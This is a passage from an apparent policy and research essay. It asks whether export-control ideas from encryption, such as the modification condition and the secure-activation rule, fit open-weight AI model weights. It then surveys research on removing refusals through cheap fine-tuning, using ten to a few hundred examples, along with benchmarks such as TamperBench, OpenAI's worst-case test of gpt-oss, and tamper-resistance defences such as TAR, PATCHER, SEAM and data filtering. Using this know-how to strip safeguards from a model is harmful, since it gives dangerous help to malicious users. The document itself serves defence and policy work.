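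This version would cover the most danger but also do the most damage to ordinary uses. A hospital wants a model that can learn medicine, and such a model can probably also learn a good deal about toxins. Before the drafters could require a model that learns well in general but learns one subject badly, they would have to show that developers can build one.

There is also a question of how much of the capacity belongs to the weights. A wealthy organisation could start with random numbers and train a capable model from nothing, so nearly any outcome is possible at some price. What a published file contributes is the saving:

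contribution of the weights = cost of reaching the capability without them − cost of reaching it with them

If other models of the same quality are already free to download, one more saves almost nothing, however well it learns.

Encryption officials release smartphones from control even though owners can install apps that use any cipher. By that precedent, knowledge that a user brings from elsewhere would not count against the model. But an app remains a separate item that its supplier must classify, while knowledge added by training becomes part of the weights. Nobody would classify the altered model unless the drafters controlled it as a new item.

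### Fixed functions and suppressed functions

The states dropped the Note's limit on key length, so anyone who buys a phone gets full-strength encryption, and the modification condition only requires that the user cannot easily change it. In principle, a product would fail the condition if its user could easily replace the cipher, whether with a weaker one or a stronger one.

For a model, the danger is the function at full strength, so the condition would have to keep that function suppressed. The condition would then need to treat changes that weaken the suppression differently from changes that strengthen it, because a regulator has no reason to stop users from making a model refuse more requests than it did on release.

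A person who replaces a product's cipher must write or obtain another one and make it work inside the product, so the quality of the result depends on their skill and the cipher they choose. An amateur's cipher is usually worse than the original. A person who removes a model's refusals, however, needs no knowledge of biology to end up with a model that can help with biology, because the developer already paid to train that knowledge into the model. The effort of removing the refusals is therefore a poor guide to the value of the capabilities they restricted, and researchers have found that effort to be small for most released models.

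The contrast is weaker in practice because fine-tuning can also add knowledge. A user who trains the second invented model on specialist material is adding something, much like a person who installs a new cipher. Most real cases probably combine what the user adds with what the model already has. For example, a user may supply facts from a specialist literature while the model supplies the ability to combine them and explain them to a beginner. An evaluator can partly separate the two by asking the altered model questions that the new material does not cover. If the model answers them, most of the knowledge was probably there already.

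Encryption products can also contain ciphers that are switched off. Such a product stays outside the main entry only if turning the cipher on requires the manufacturer's secure activation. According to BIS, this rule was in a separate decontrol note until the 2016 Wassenaar changes moved it into the entry itself without changing what it released.

The activation rule is a closer analogy for model weights than the modification condition is, because it was written for functions that are present but dormant. Without any key or certificate from the developer, users of an open-weight model can reach the capability that its refusals block. Under the rule, that capability would therefore count as present, and safety training would not release the model from control.

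Another provision of the 2022 list releases certain smart cards that protect personal data stored on them if, among other things, the cryptographic capability is "not user-accessible". The card contains the function, but its holder cannot access it. A bank can promise this because the chip resists inspection and the bank personalises the card before issuing it. The developer of an open-weight model gives users every weight, with no such barrier.

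### Whether weights are software or technology

A condition must also belong to a control-list entry, and which entry depends on how weights are classified. The Cryptography Note releases equipment and software from control, but not technology, which has its own entry, 5.E.2.

The list defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as a "sequence of instructions" that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. A weights file contains no instructions; those are in a separate, fairly short program that reads the weights and performs the multiplications. But ordinary software is also full of numbers. Many programs that run AES contain a table of 256 fixed values, and officials would be unlikely to classify the table separately from the program. A model supplied with the program that runs it therefore looks like software, while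 a bare weights file looks more like a component. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law journal article, treats controls on models as controls on "AI software" and describes the existing ones as narrow and aimed only at niche closed-weight systems.

The list defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This information can take the form of technical data, and the examples include formulae, tables and models. The word "models" doesn't settle whether AI models count as technology, because, as Mayer Brown's lawyers point out, the American definition has contained it since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

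It is harder to say which product the weights are information for. If it is a chat program, the weights are what the program needs in order to run, and the dual-use list's General Technology Note releases the minimum technology necessary to operate an uncontrolled item. The weights might then be released in the same way as an instruction manual. If the product is something the list controls, such as a high-powered laser, the note covers only technology that is "required" for it, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. A general-purpose model is not peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance of any item. Mayer Brown's lawyers make a similar complaint about Commerce's letter of 12 June, which did not identify the controlled items that Anthropic's models were supposed to be necessary for.

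Technology can also take the form of technical assistance, which includes instruction, skills and consulting. A model's answers to an engineer's questions resemble a consultant's advice, perhaps more than a weights file resembles a blueprint. But then the controlled item would be the answer, not the file. Reddie similarly observes that when developers run models on their own servers, users abroad gain access to a capability without ever possessing the technology. People who download an open-weight model have both the capability and the technology.

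US officials have so far classified model weights as technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added controls on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models under 4E091, where the E marks a technology entry. The National Law Review likewise refers to "technology described by 4E091". The Commerce Department does not enforce the rule. Mayer Brown's lawyers read it as leaving open whether a whole model, as opposed to its weights, is technology.

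Whether weights count as software or technology affects how a modification condition could be drafted. If they are software, the General Software Note would release any that were sold at retail without restriction and were easy to install, whether or not users could modify them. To add a modification condition, the drafters would have to exclude weights from that note and write a separate one, as they did for encryption in 1998. If weights are technology, there is no retail release to adapt, and a modification condition fits badly because people acquire know-how in order to make and change things.

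A weights file is hard to classify because it is a finished product to someone who runs it and material for another model to someone who fine-tunes it. The encryption rules put products and know-how in different entries and allow retail release only for products. Because a single weights file has both uses, the drafters would have to release it as a product on condition that it could not easily serve as material for another model. A separate entry with its own definition of weights would probably be clearer than classifying them as either products or know-how.

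For models that anyone may already download, though, it matters little whether weights are called software or technology, because the public-domain release covers both. BIS explains that American rules also exclude both once they are publicly available. Under the Wassenaar definition, copyright doesn't disqualify a file. A licence that forbade users to pass the weights on probably would, while one that only banned certain uses might not. The choice between software and technology wouldn't matter much unless the drafters closed the public-domain route for some weights.

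Whatever label it used, the control would still raise a constitutional question in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. Under such protections, a control on a precisely named capability would probably be easier to defend than one on "unsafe functionality".

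### The item assessed and the item used

The case for borrowing the modification condition is the same whether the function is fixed or suppressed. An authority can examine only one copy of a product, but it relies on the result for millions of others. The most plausible purpose of the condition in encryption is to justify that reliance. This is at least as important for models, because users can alter a published file after an evaluator has tested it. The Note of 1998 is also a precedent for suppressing a function, since the authorities then wanted retail encryption to stay weak after sale.

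The problem with this argument is that criminals have less reason to modify encryption than to modify a model. A criminal who wants to hide messages can use an unmodified phone and gains nothing by replacing the cipher. Hardly anyone has a reason to defeat the modification condition, so a weak test works well enough for encryption. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has a strong reason to remove its refusals, and a test that stops only casual users would miss the few people the rule exists to stop.

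An authority can also make the item it assesses match the item people use by removing the model's refusals before testing it. The result would then hold for copies whose refusals users had removed, so it would no longer matter how easily users could remove them. For refusals, this seems better than a modification condition.

This approach works less well for knowledge that users add, because an evaluator cannot try all the further training someone might attempt. A condition on what users can easily change would still be useful for such knowledge, but it would have to cover the model's capacity to learn, which encryption officials have been able to ignore when approving phones.

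## What it costs to change a released model's behaviour

Encryption officials decide whether users can easily change a product by looking at the form in which the supplier delivers it. AI researchers have tested this directly by spending a known amount to alter a published model and measuring how it behaves afterwards. The cost depends mostly on the change the user wants. Making a model stop refusing requests is cheap for almost every model that researchers have tested. Teaching a model a hazardous skill it lacks takes more money and much better data, and the gains were limited when OpenAI tried this on its own model.

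### The 2023 findings

Researchers first put prices on these changes in 2023. Qi and colleagues warned in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even excellent safety training may not survive further training by customers. Ten examples and a few dollars were enough to remove the safety behaviour of one commercial model that customers could fine-tune on its developer's servers, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on terrorist use of AI. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, which has 70 billion weights, for under 200 dollars of computing (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

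*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) questions whether restricting downloads would help, because Qi and colleagues succeeded with a model whose weights were never public. It adds that most commercial developers now let customers fine-tune their models. This is a fair objection to the idea that only open-weight models are fragile. But a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the training data, turn a customer away, and withdraw an altered model. It can do none of this once the weights are public, and altering the model is then also far cheaper, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out.

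### TamperBench

The models of 2023 are obsolete, and for several years each research group tested newer ones in its own way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes one result. Inventors of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other teams attack the defences, even the best hold for only several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights).

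*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The models came from Meta's Llama 3 family, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the French company Mistral. Some were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, and others were the finished versions. Five were copies of one Llama model, each hardened against tampering by other researchers.

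The team altered each model in nine ways. Two were fine-tuning on harmless material, as a well-meaning business might do, and six were fine-tuning on harmful material, as a malicious user might do. For the last, the team disturbed the model's internal computation while it ran, without changing the weights.

To score harm, the team used an automated grader called StrongREJECT, which reads a model's answers to harmful requests and gives each a mark between 0 and 1. An answer scores high if it complies with the request and is specific and convincing. To score usefulness, the team gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tried 40 versions of each alteration on each model and reported the worst result that left the model nearly as useful as before:

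reported harm = highest harm score among attempts where usefulness after ≥ 0.9 × usefulness before

A model that had answered 50 percent of the questions correctly therefore had to answer at least 45 percent correctly after the change. When the search for the highest harm score ran without this limit, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's correct answers from 59 to 18 percent. A model damaged that badly may agree to every request and still give no practical help, so its harm score would exaggerate the danger.

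Even with the limit, the team found at least one alteration for each of the 21 models that pushed its harm score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The average over all the malicious methods was between 0.82 and 0.85 for these models, so an attacker wouldn't need to find one particular method that works. The most effective method gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Disturbing the internal computation had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

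Ordinary safety training seems to offer little lasting protection. In the Qwen3 family, the finished models resisted malicious tampering slightly better than the base models. For the version with 4 billion weights, the average score after tampering was 0.76 for the finished model and 0.84 for the base model, where a lower score means more resistance. In the Llama family, the finished models scored higher than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing. One finished Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little safeguard to remove.

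Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary trial. With only 64 harmful examples, the team raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, against 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, against 0.81 for a smaller version. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that the difference in dangerous capability between a released model and a copy stripped of its safeguards grows with the model's size. Larger models therefore seem about as easy to alter, and removing their refusals exposes more dangerous capability.

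The hardened models did only slightly better. One of the five reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before tampering it answered only about 18 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Another kept its usefulness, but its average harm score under malicious tampering was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. The team itself then applied seven published defences to three models. Most changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04. Two defences left the Llama models barely able to answer the questions, and the harm scores after tampering were still 0.70 or more.

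Some defences held against a weaker attacker limited to 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. After the team tuned one defence, Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But every tuned defence failed against the full-strength attack, with harm scores of at least 0.82. The same model can therefore pass or fail a test of whether users can "easily" change it, depending on how much effort the tester assumes.

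Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, which might give different results. A high harm score shows only that a model's answer is specific and convincing. Testing whether the answer would work in a laboratory is much harder.

### OpenAI's test of its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the larger of the two models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget that might run to millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch and so would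 benefit from having the weights.

OpenAI first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability, as measured by a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

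In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In other tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin.

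In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team tried several other ways to improve performance, and none added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures they saw were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

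Comparing the two subjects helps separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of adding skill. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing the refusals and adding the browser. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused in the tests, and specialist training alone added little.

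Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of models people could already download, but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. The team also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could raise the total risk to a dangerous level.

OpenAI's researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that releasing it added little risk. Their conclusion is weakened by the small amount of specialist data they used, which covered only some of the relevant skills. A better-prepared attacker might have gained more. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight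 models ever be safe?*, also object that OpenAI made the release decision under its own rules and without outside oversight.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The British and American government AI testing institutes had evaluated the company's hosted version, and the Combating Terrorism Center reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, so a user who wanted that kind of help might not need to modify the model.

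Few developers publish this sort of test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. Some developers do test copies without refusals. Before releasing the Swiss open-weight model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers ran their tests for malicious use on such copies as well as on the intended release, to confirm that the dangerous capabilities were absent and not merely blocked by refusals. These tests cover only the easy change to a model, which is removing its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and recommends assessing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning.

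### Computation, data and skill

The word "easily" in the modification condition could refer to money, materials or expertise. Altering a model can take little of one and a lot of another.

Computation costs little when a user only wants to remove refusals. Lermen and colleagues needed 200 dollars in 2023, which almost anyone could afford. Casper and colleagues add that even if a model withstands thousands of training steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A regulator who measured resistance in steps could thus record a hundredfold improvement that delays an attacker only briefly.

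A model's size can matter more than the cost of retraining it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 5.6 terabytes, forty times as much as a model with 70 billion weights. Few individuals could run it at home. The Combating Terrorism Center considers this only a logistical barrier, because someone with enough hardware could strip the safeguards from a very large model and offer it to others as an online service. The Center adds that removing safeguards becomes harder as models grow and can damage their performance. Nobody has shown publicly whether the newest and largest models resist this removal.

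The two kinds of change differ most clearly in how much **data** they need. Researchers have removed refusals with ten, 64 or about a hundred examples. So few are enough because the examples only have to make the model more willing to answer, without teaching it anything new. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that even fine-tuning designed to suppress harmful capabilities can be undone within minutes using a few dozen examples.

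Adding a skill requires training data that teaches it. OpenAI combined public datasets, its own specialist collections and artificial examples, and Wallace and colleagues observed that assembling some of this took more expertise than a novice has. Even so, the modest size of the data was one of the main limits on their result. Casper and colleagues list how well a shortage of data would hold back a real attacker as an open question. The answer probably varies by subject, since good material on software flaws is much easier to find than good material on handling dangerous pathogens.

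Removing a model's safeguards takes skill, but once one skilled person shares an altered copy, users without that skill can download it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and the greater concern is highly motivated malicious users. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of altered copies on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. In a 2026 trial of 27 models by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, two models with their safeguards removed answered 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism.

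If the first person spends F on removing the safeguards, and each of n users then spends d on downloading and running the altered copy, the average cost per user is:

cost per user = F/n + d

If F is 200 dollars and there are a thousand users, the removal costs each of them 20 cents. The number of users hardly matters when F is that small. It matters more for an expensive alteration, such as a million dollars of specialist training, because a group that spent so much might share the result or keep it secret. Websites can delete altered copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such deletion as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It is a weaker barrier to people who already have a copy or know someone who does.

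| Change | Computation | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals from a commercial model, 2023 (Combating Terrorism Center) | A few dollars | Ten examples | Safety behaviour gone |
| Remove refusals from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | 30 trial runs | 64 examples | Harm score of 0.93 out of 1 |
| Add biological skill to gpt-oss, 2025 (Wallace and colleagues) | Attacker's budget assumed to reach millions of dollars | Specialist collections, partly built by experts | About level with o3 |
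| Add hacking skill to gpt-oss, 2025 (Wallace and colleagues) | Same assumption | 264 hacking puzzles | No clear improvement |

These figures come from researchers who know the field well, so a beginner without help would probably spend more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies a gap in the evidence on how well protective techniques work against real misuse. Laboratory results show what a competent person can do to a model, but not how often people with harmful aims try.

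### Losing safeguards by accident

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets reduced a model's safety, though less than harmful data did. Hossain and colleagues saw the same pattern in newer models. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

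The arithmetic of training suggests why this happens. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on clinical notes, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusals depend on the same weights. Let S be a measure of how far the model's behaviour departs from what its safety training intended, and let δ be the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights θ. For small changes:

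S(θ + δ) ≈ S(θ) + ∇S(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here ∇S(θ) is the slope of S at the released weights, and H describes how S curves around them. Safety training pushes S down towards a minimum. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the middle term vanishes, and the last term cannot be negative. Fine-tuning that ignores S can then leave it the same or make it worse, much as a step in a random direction from the bottom of a valley will probably lead uphill.

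This is a simplification, since developers stop safety training well before an exact minimum and fine-tuning changes may not be small. It still fits the finding that harmless data do less damage, because malicious data push the weights in a direction that raises S steeply, while clinical notes do so only by chance. The data people use for fine-tuning probably add to the effect, because they consist largely of requests followed by helpful answers, which would strengthen a model's general tendency to answer.

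Encryption products have no real equivalent. A router's owner can rename the network or add a printer without risk of weakening the cipher. The modification condition also does not mention intent, so on a literal reading a model fails if its safeguards often weaken during ordinary use, even when nobody wanted them to. The hospital might never notice, because its staff have no reason to ask the model about weapons. If it then shared the adapted model with other hospitals or published it, every recipient would get the weaker safeguards too.

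A well-meaning user can help prevent this. Hossain and colleagues describe techniques that protect a model's safety behaviour during fine-tuning or repair it afterwards. They work only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to apply them, so they could help the hospital but would not hinder someone who wants to remove the refusals.

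## Methods for making weights resist modification

A developer who wants a safeguard to survive modification by others has to build it into the weights before publishing them. Researchers have tried to do this by training the model against simulated tampering, by making harmful training ruin the model, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and by slowing down all later training.

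A protected model also has to remain useful. A developer could make any model resistant by overwriting its weights with noise, so a resistance figure means little without a measure of what the model can still do. Ideally, the protection would stop only harmful training, so that downloaders can still adapt the model to their own work.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can run, for example, 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers who could spend a large part of the original training budget, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

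The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. Then a training loop begins, which the team ran 750 times in its main experiments. In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how much hazardous ability the copy has regained, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will regain less. The loop searches for weights θ that minimise

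λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked copy has recovered the hazardous ability. L_retain is high when the original model gets worse at harmless text, and the two λ values set the balance between these terms. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, so the team treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, which takes much less computation.

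The defense depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. The team first tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the model learned to produce a huge error in the attacker's first few steps, after which the error fell and the attack succeeded. The team then rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its guesses evenly over the possible next words, and the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point.

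To test TAR, the team used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The team protected Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then attacked it with up to 26 variants of fine-tuning.

| Subject | WMDP score, unprotected | WMDP score with TAR, before attack | WMDP score with TAR, average after attacks | Score on unrelated subjects, without and with TAR |
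|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

A model treated with an older method for removing knowledge started with a similar biology score, 31.2 percent, but the same attacks brought it back to 64.9 percent. TAR substantially weakened the protected models in unrelated subjects, where their scores fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

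TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. After tampering, the protected model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. The team reported that TAR was less effective against some attacks unlike those used in its training.

Other researchers then found more serious weaknesses. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran case studies on defences said to survive fine-tuning and warned against relying on them in their current state. They advised limiting each claim to a well-defined, rigorously examined attacker. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, chose not to use TAR even for comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate. They say that Qi and colleagues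 and another team had found that models trained with TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later measured how much TAR delays an attacker in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned protected and unprotected Llama models and counted the steps until each scored 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions. In four of their five configurations, the TAR model needed between 66 and 126 steps, three to seven times as many as an unprotected model. In the gentlest configuration, it still scored only 31 percent after 510 steps. TAR therefore slows an attacker, but one who tries a few configurations can still succeed in about a hundred steps.

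*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, published in June 2026, traces the weakness of such defences to the short attacks they practise on. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also gives a bound on how far the defender's training signal strays from the ideal one:

relative error ≤ η · [M₁ · T_test + M₂ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

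T_test is the number of steps a real attacker takes, T_train is the number the defender simulates, and η is the step size. M₁, M₂ and G describe the shape of the two training problems. Longer simulated attacks shrink the second term of the error, which vanishes when they are as long as the real one. The first term remains even then, and it grows with the length of the real attack.

Long practice attacks would be very expensive if the developer ran a new one for every adjustment of the model, as TAR does. The successor method, called PATCHER, runs one attack, records the total shift δ that it causes in the weights, and reuses that shift for the next 1,000 adjustments. Each adjustment lowers

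½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

so that the model behaves safely both as released and after the shift. With 15 rounds of 300 attack steps, the defender simulates 4,500 steps in all. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 adjustments would have taken 4.5 million.

In the main test, the inventors attacked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps. On three sets of harmful requests, it answered 18, 18 and 27 percent, compared with 56, 39 and 59 percent for a model with ordinary safety training. Its accuracy on mathematics problems stayed about the same after fine-tuning.

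The gains shrank when the attacker's examples came from a source not used in PATCHER's training. In the worst case, the protected model answered 71 percent of requests, against 76 percent for a model with ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. The defence seems to generalise only partly from the attacks used in training, which was also a problem with TAR.

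In the same comparison, models protected with TAR did worse than those with ordinary safety training, answering 91 percent of one set of requests they were meant to refuse, compared with 56 percent. However, the comparison used a rival team's version of TAR on a small model, and it tested refusals, where TAR had always been weakest. PATCHER's figures also come from its inventors. TAR looked strong in its inventors' tests, so independent tests will be a better guide to how well PATCHER works.

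### Making harmful training damage the model

A developer can try to arrange the weights so that harmful training spoils the model, instead of delaying the attacker. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces one such method, SEAM, which relies on the direction in which training moves the weights.

Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for useful ones. An attacker's training step changes the weights from θ to θ − η · g_a. For a small step, the model's error on useful work, L_b, becomes

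L_b(θ − η · g_a) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · (g_a · g_b)

Harmful training also improves the model's useful work when the two gradients point in similar directions (g_a · g_b is positive), and worsens it when they point in opposite directions (g_a · g_b is negative).

SEAM compares the directions of the gradients using their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training lowers this similarity. It also raises the model's error on harmful answers, so that an attacker must take more steps and damage the model more in the process, and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

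Calculating exactly how to lower the similarity would require the second derivatives of the model's error, one for each pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, far too many to store. Wang and colleagues instead estimate their effect by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights, and they derive a limit on the error in this estimate.

SEAM reduced the model's performance only slightly before any attack. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 51.6 percent on average without SEAM and 50.8 percent with it. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. The protected model classified film reviews slightly better than the original (94.4 percent against 94.0) and did slightly worse on mathematics problems (17.3 against 18.8).

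Under the strongest harmful training, the average score on the four tests fell below 30 percent, close to random guessing on some of them. In another experiment, the inventors attacked the model with kinds of harm that were not used in SEAM's training. An unprotected model reached a harmfulness score of about 78 out of 100 and kept its abilities. The protected model scored zero, but its average on the four tests dropped from 50.9 to 26.6 percent.

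Wang and colleagues count a model as broken if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 and its average test score exceeds 30 percent. No attack in their main comparison produced a model that met both conditions. In their experiment with unfamiliar harms, however, the weakest attack left the protected model with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and an average test score of 49.7 percent, so it narrowly counted as broken. An unprotected model's harmfulness reached 27.1 under the same attack, so SEAM still helped, but the weakest attack did more harm than the strong ones.

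The collapse also spoils only one copy, and an attacker can start again from the downloaded file with another approach. The defence therefore works only if every approach within the attacker's means fails. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed to defeat SEAM, and SEAM withstood them. They leave for future work attacks built to gain one harmful skill while preserving the model's general abilities, which is what a serious attacker would want. They also have not tested SEAM on very large models.

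Attackers may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the success rate of harmful requests against protected models from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent without fine-tuning the models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, so they have to hide it well. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, instead tried to keep models from learning it, by removing biology texts relevant to weapons from the training data and training models from scratch on the rest.

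Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passes any document with fewer than two of them. In the second, a small language model estimates whether each flagged document is about the hazardous subject. The first stage flagged about 8 percent of the documents, and in the strictest version the team removed all of these without running the second stage. The whole procedure took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

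The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure hazardous knowledge, they first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on it. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall loss.

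The team then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had, and were the most resistant in every test but one. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring back any hazardous knowledge, because the filtered models had never had it, but it quickly undid a leading defence applied after training. This result is probably the more relevant one for the hospital that fine-tunes on clinical notes.

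Rosati and colleagues found much less resistance when they tested a filtered model. In one configuration it passed 60 percent on WMDP biology after about 126 steps, and in another it was still at 48 percent after 510. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Their model scored 41 percent before any attack, which suggests that, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they did not remove the guessable questions. Step counts are also hard to compare between laboratories, because the number of examples per step can vary. The 10,000-step result therefore doesn't guarantee the same resistance to other attacks.

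Filtering has a more basic limit, because a model can use information it never learned. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, and much of the biology score of OpenAI's altered gpt-oss came from using a web browser.

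O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a person could easily find the information without it. That is true for single facts, but less so if the user needs the model to combine and explain many sources. A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, and it stopped the filtered models from using the passages. No defence worked when the team combined fine-tuning with passages in the prompt.

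Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models became no more robust and sometimes less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can only learn from a small set of documents, and fails for general dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They tried to go further by training on false biology documents, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

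Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a subject but does not change its capacity to learn it later. In the hypothetical table of three models, filtering produces the second model, which never learned the subject but could, instead of the first, which learned it and then learned to refuse. The value of filtering depends on how hard it is to teach the subject afterwards.

### What 305 million tokens of fine-tuning cost

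The published figures allow a rough estimate of that price. For each token of training text, a model does about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out the gradient. The usual rule is therefore

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the attack that the filtered models withstood, this gives

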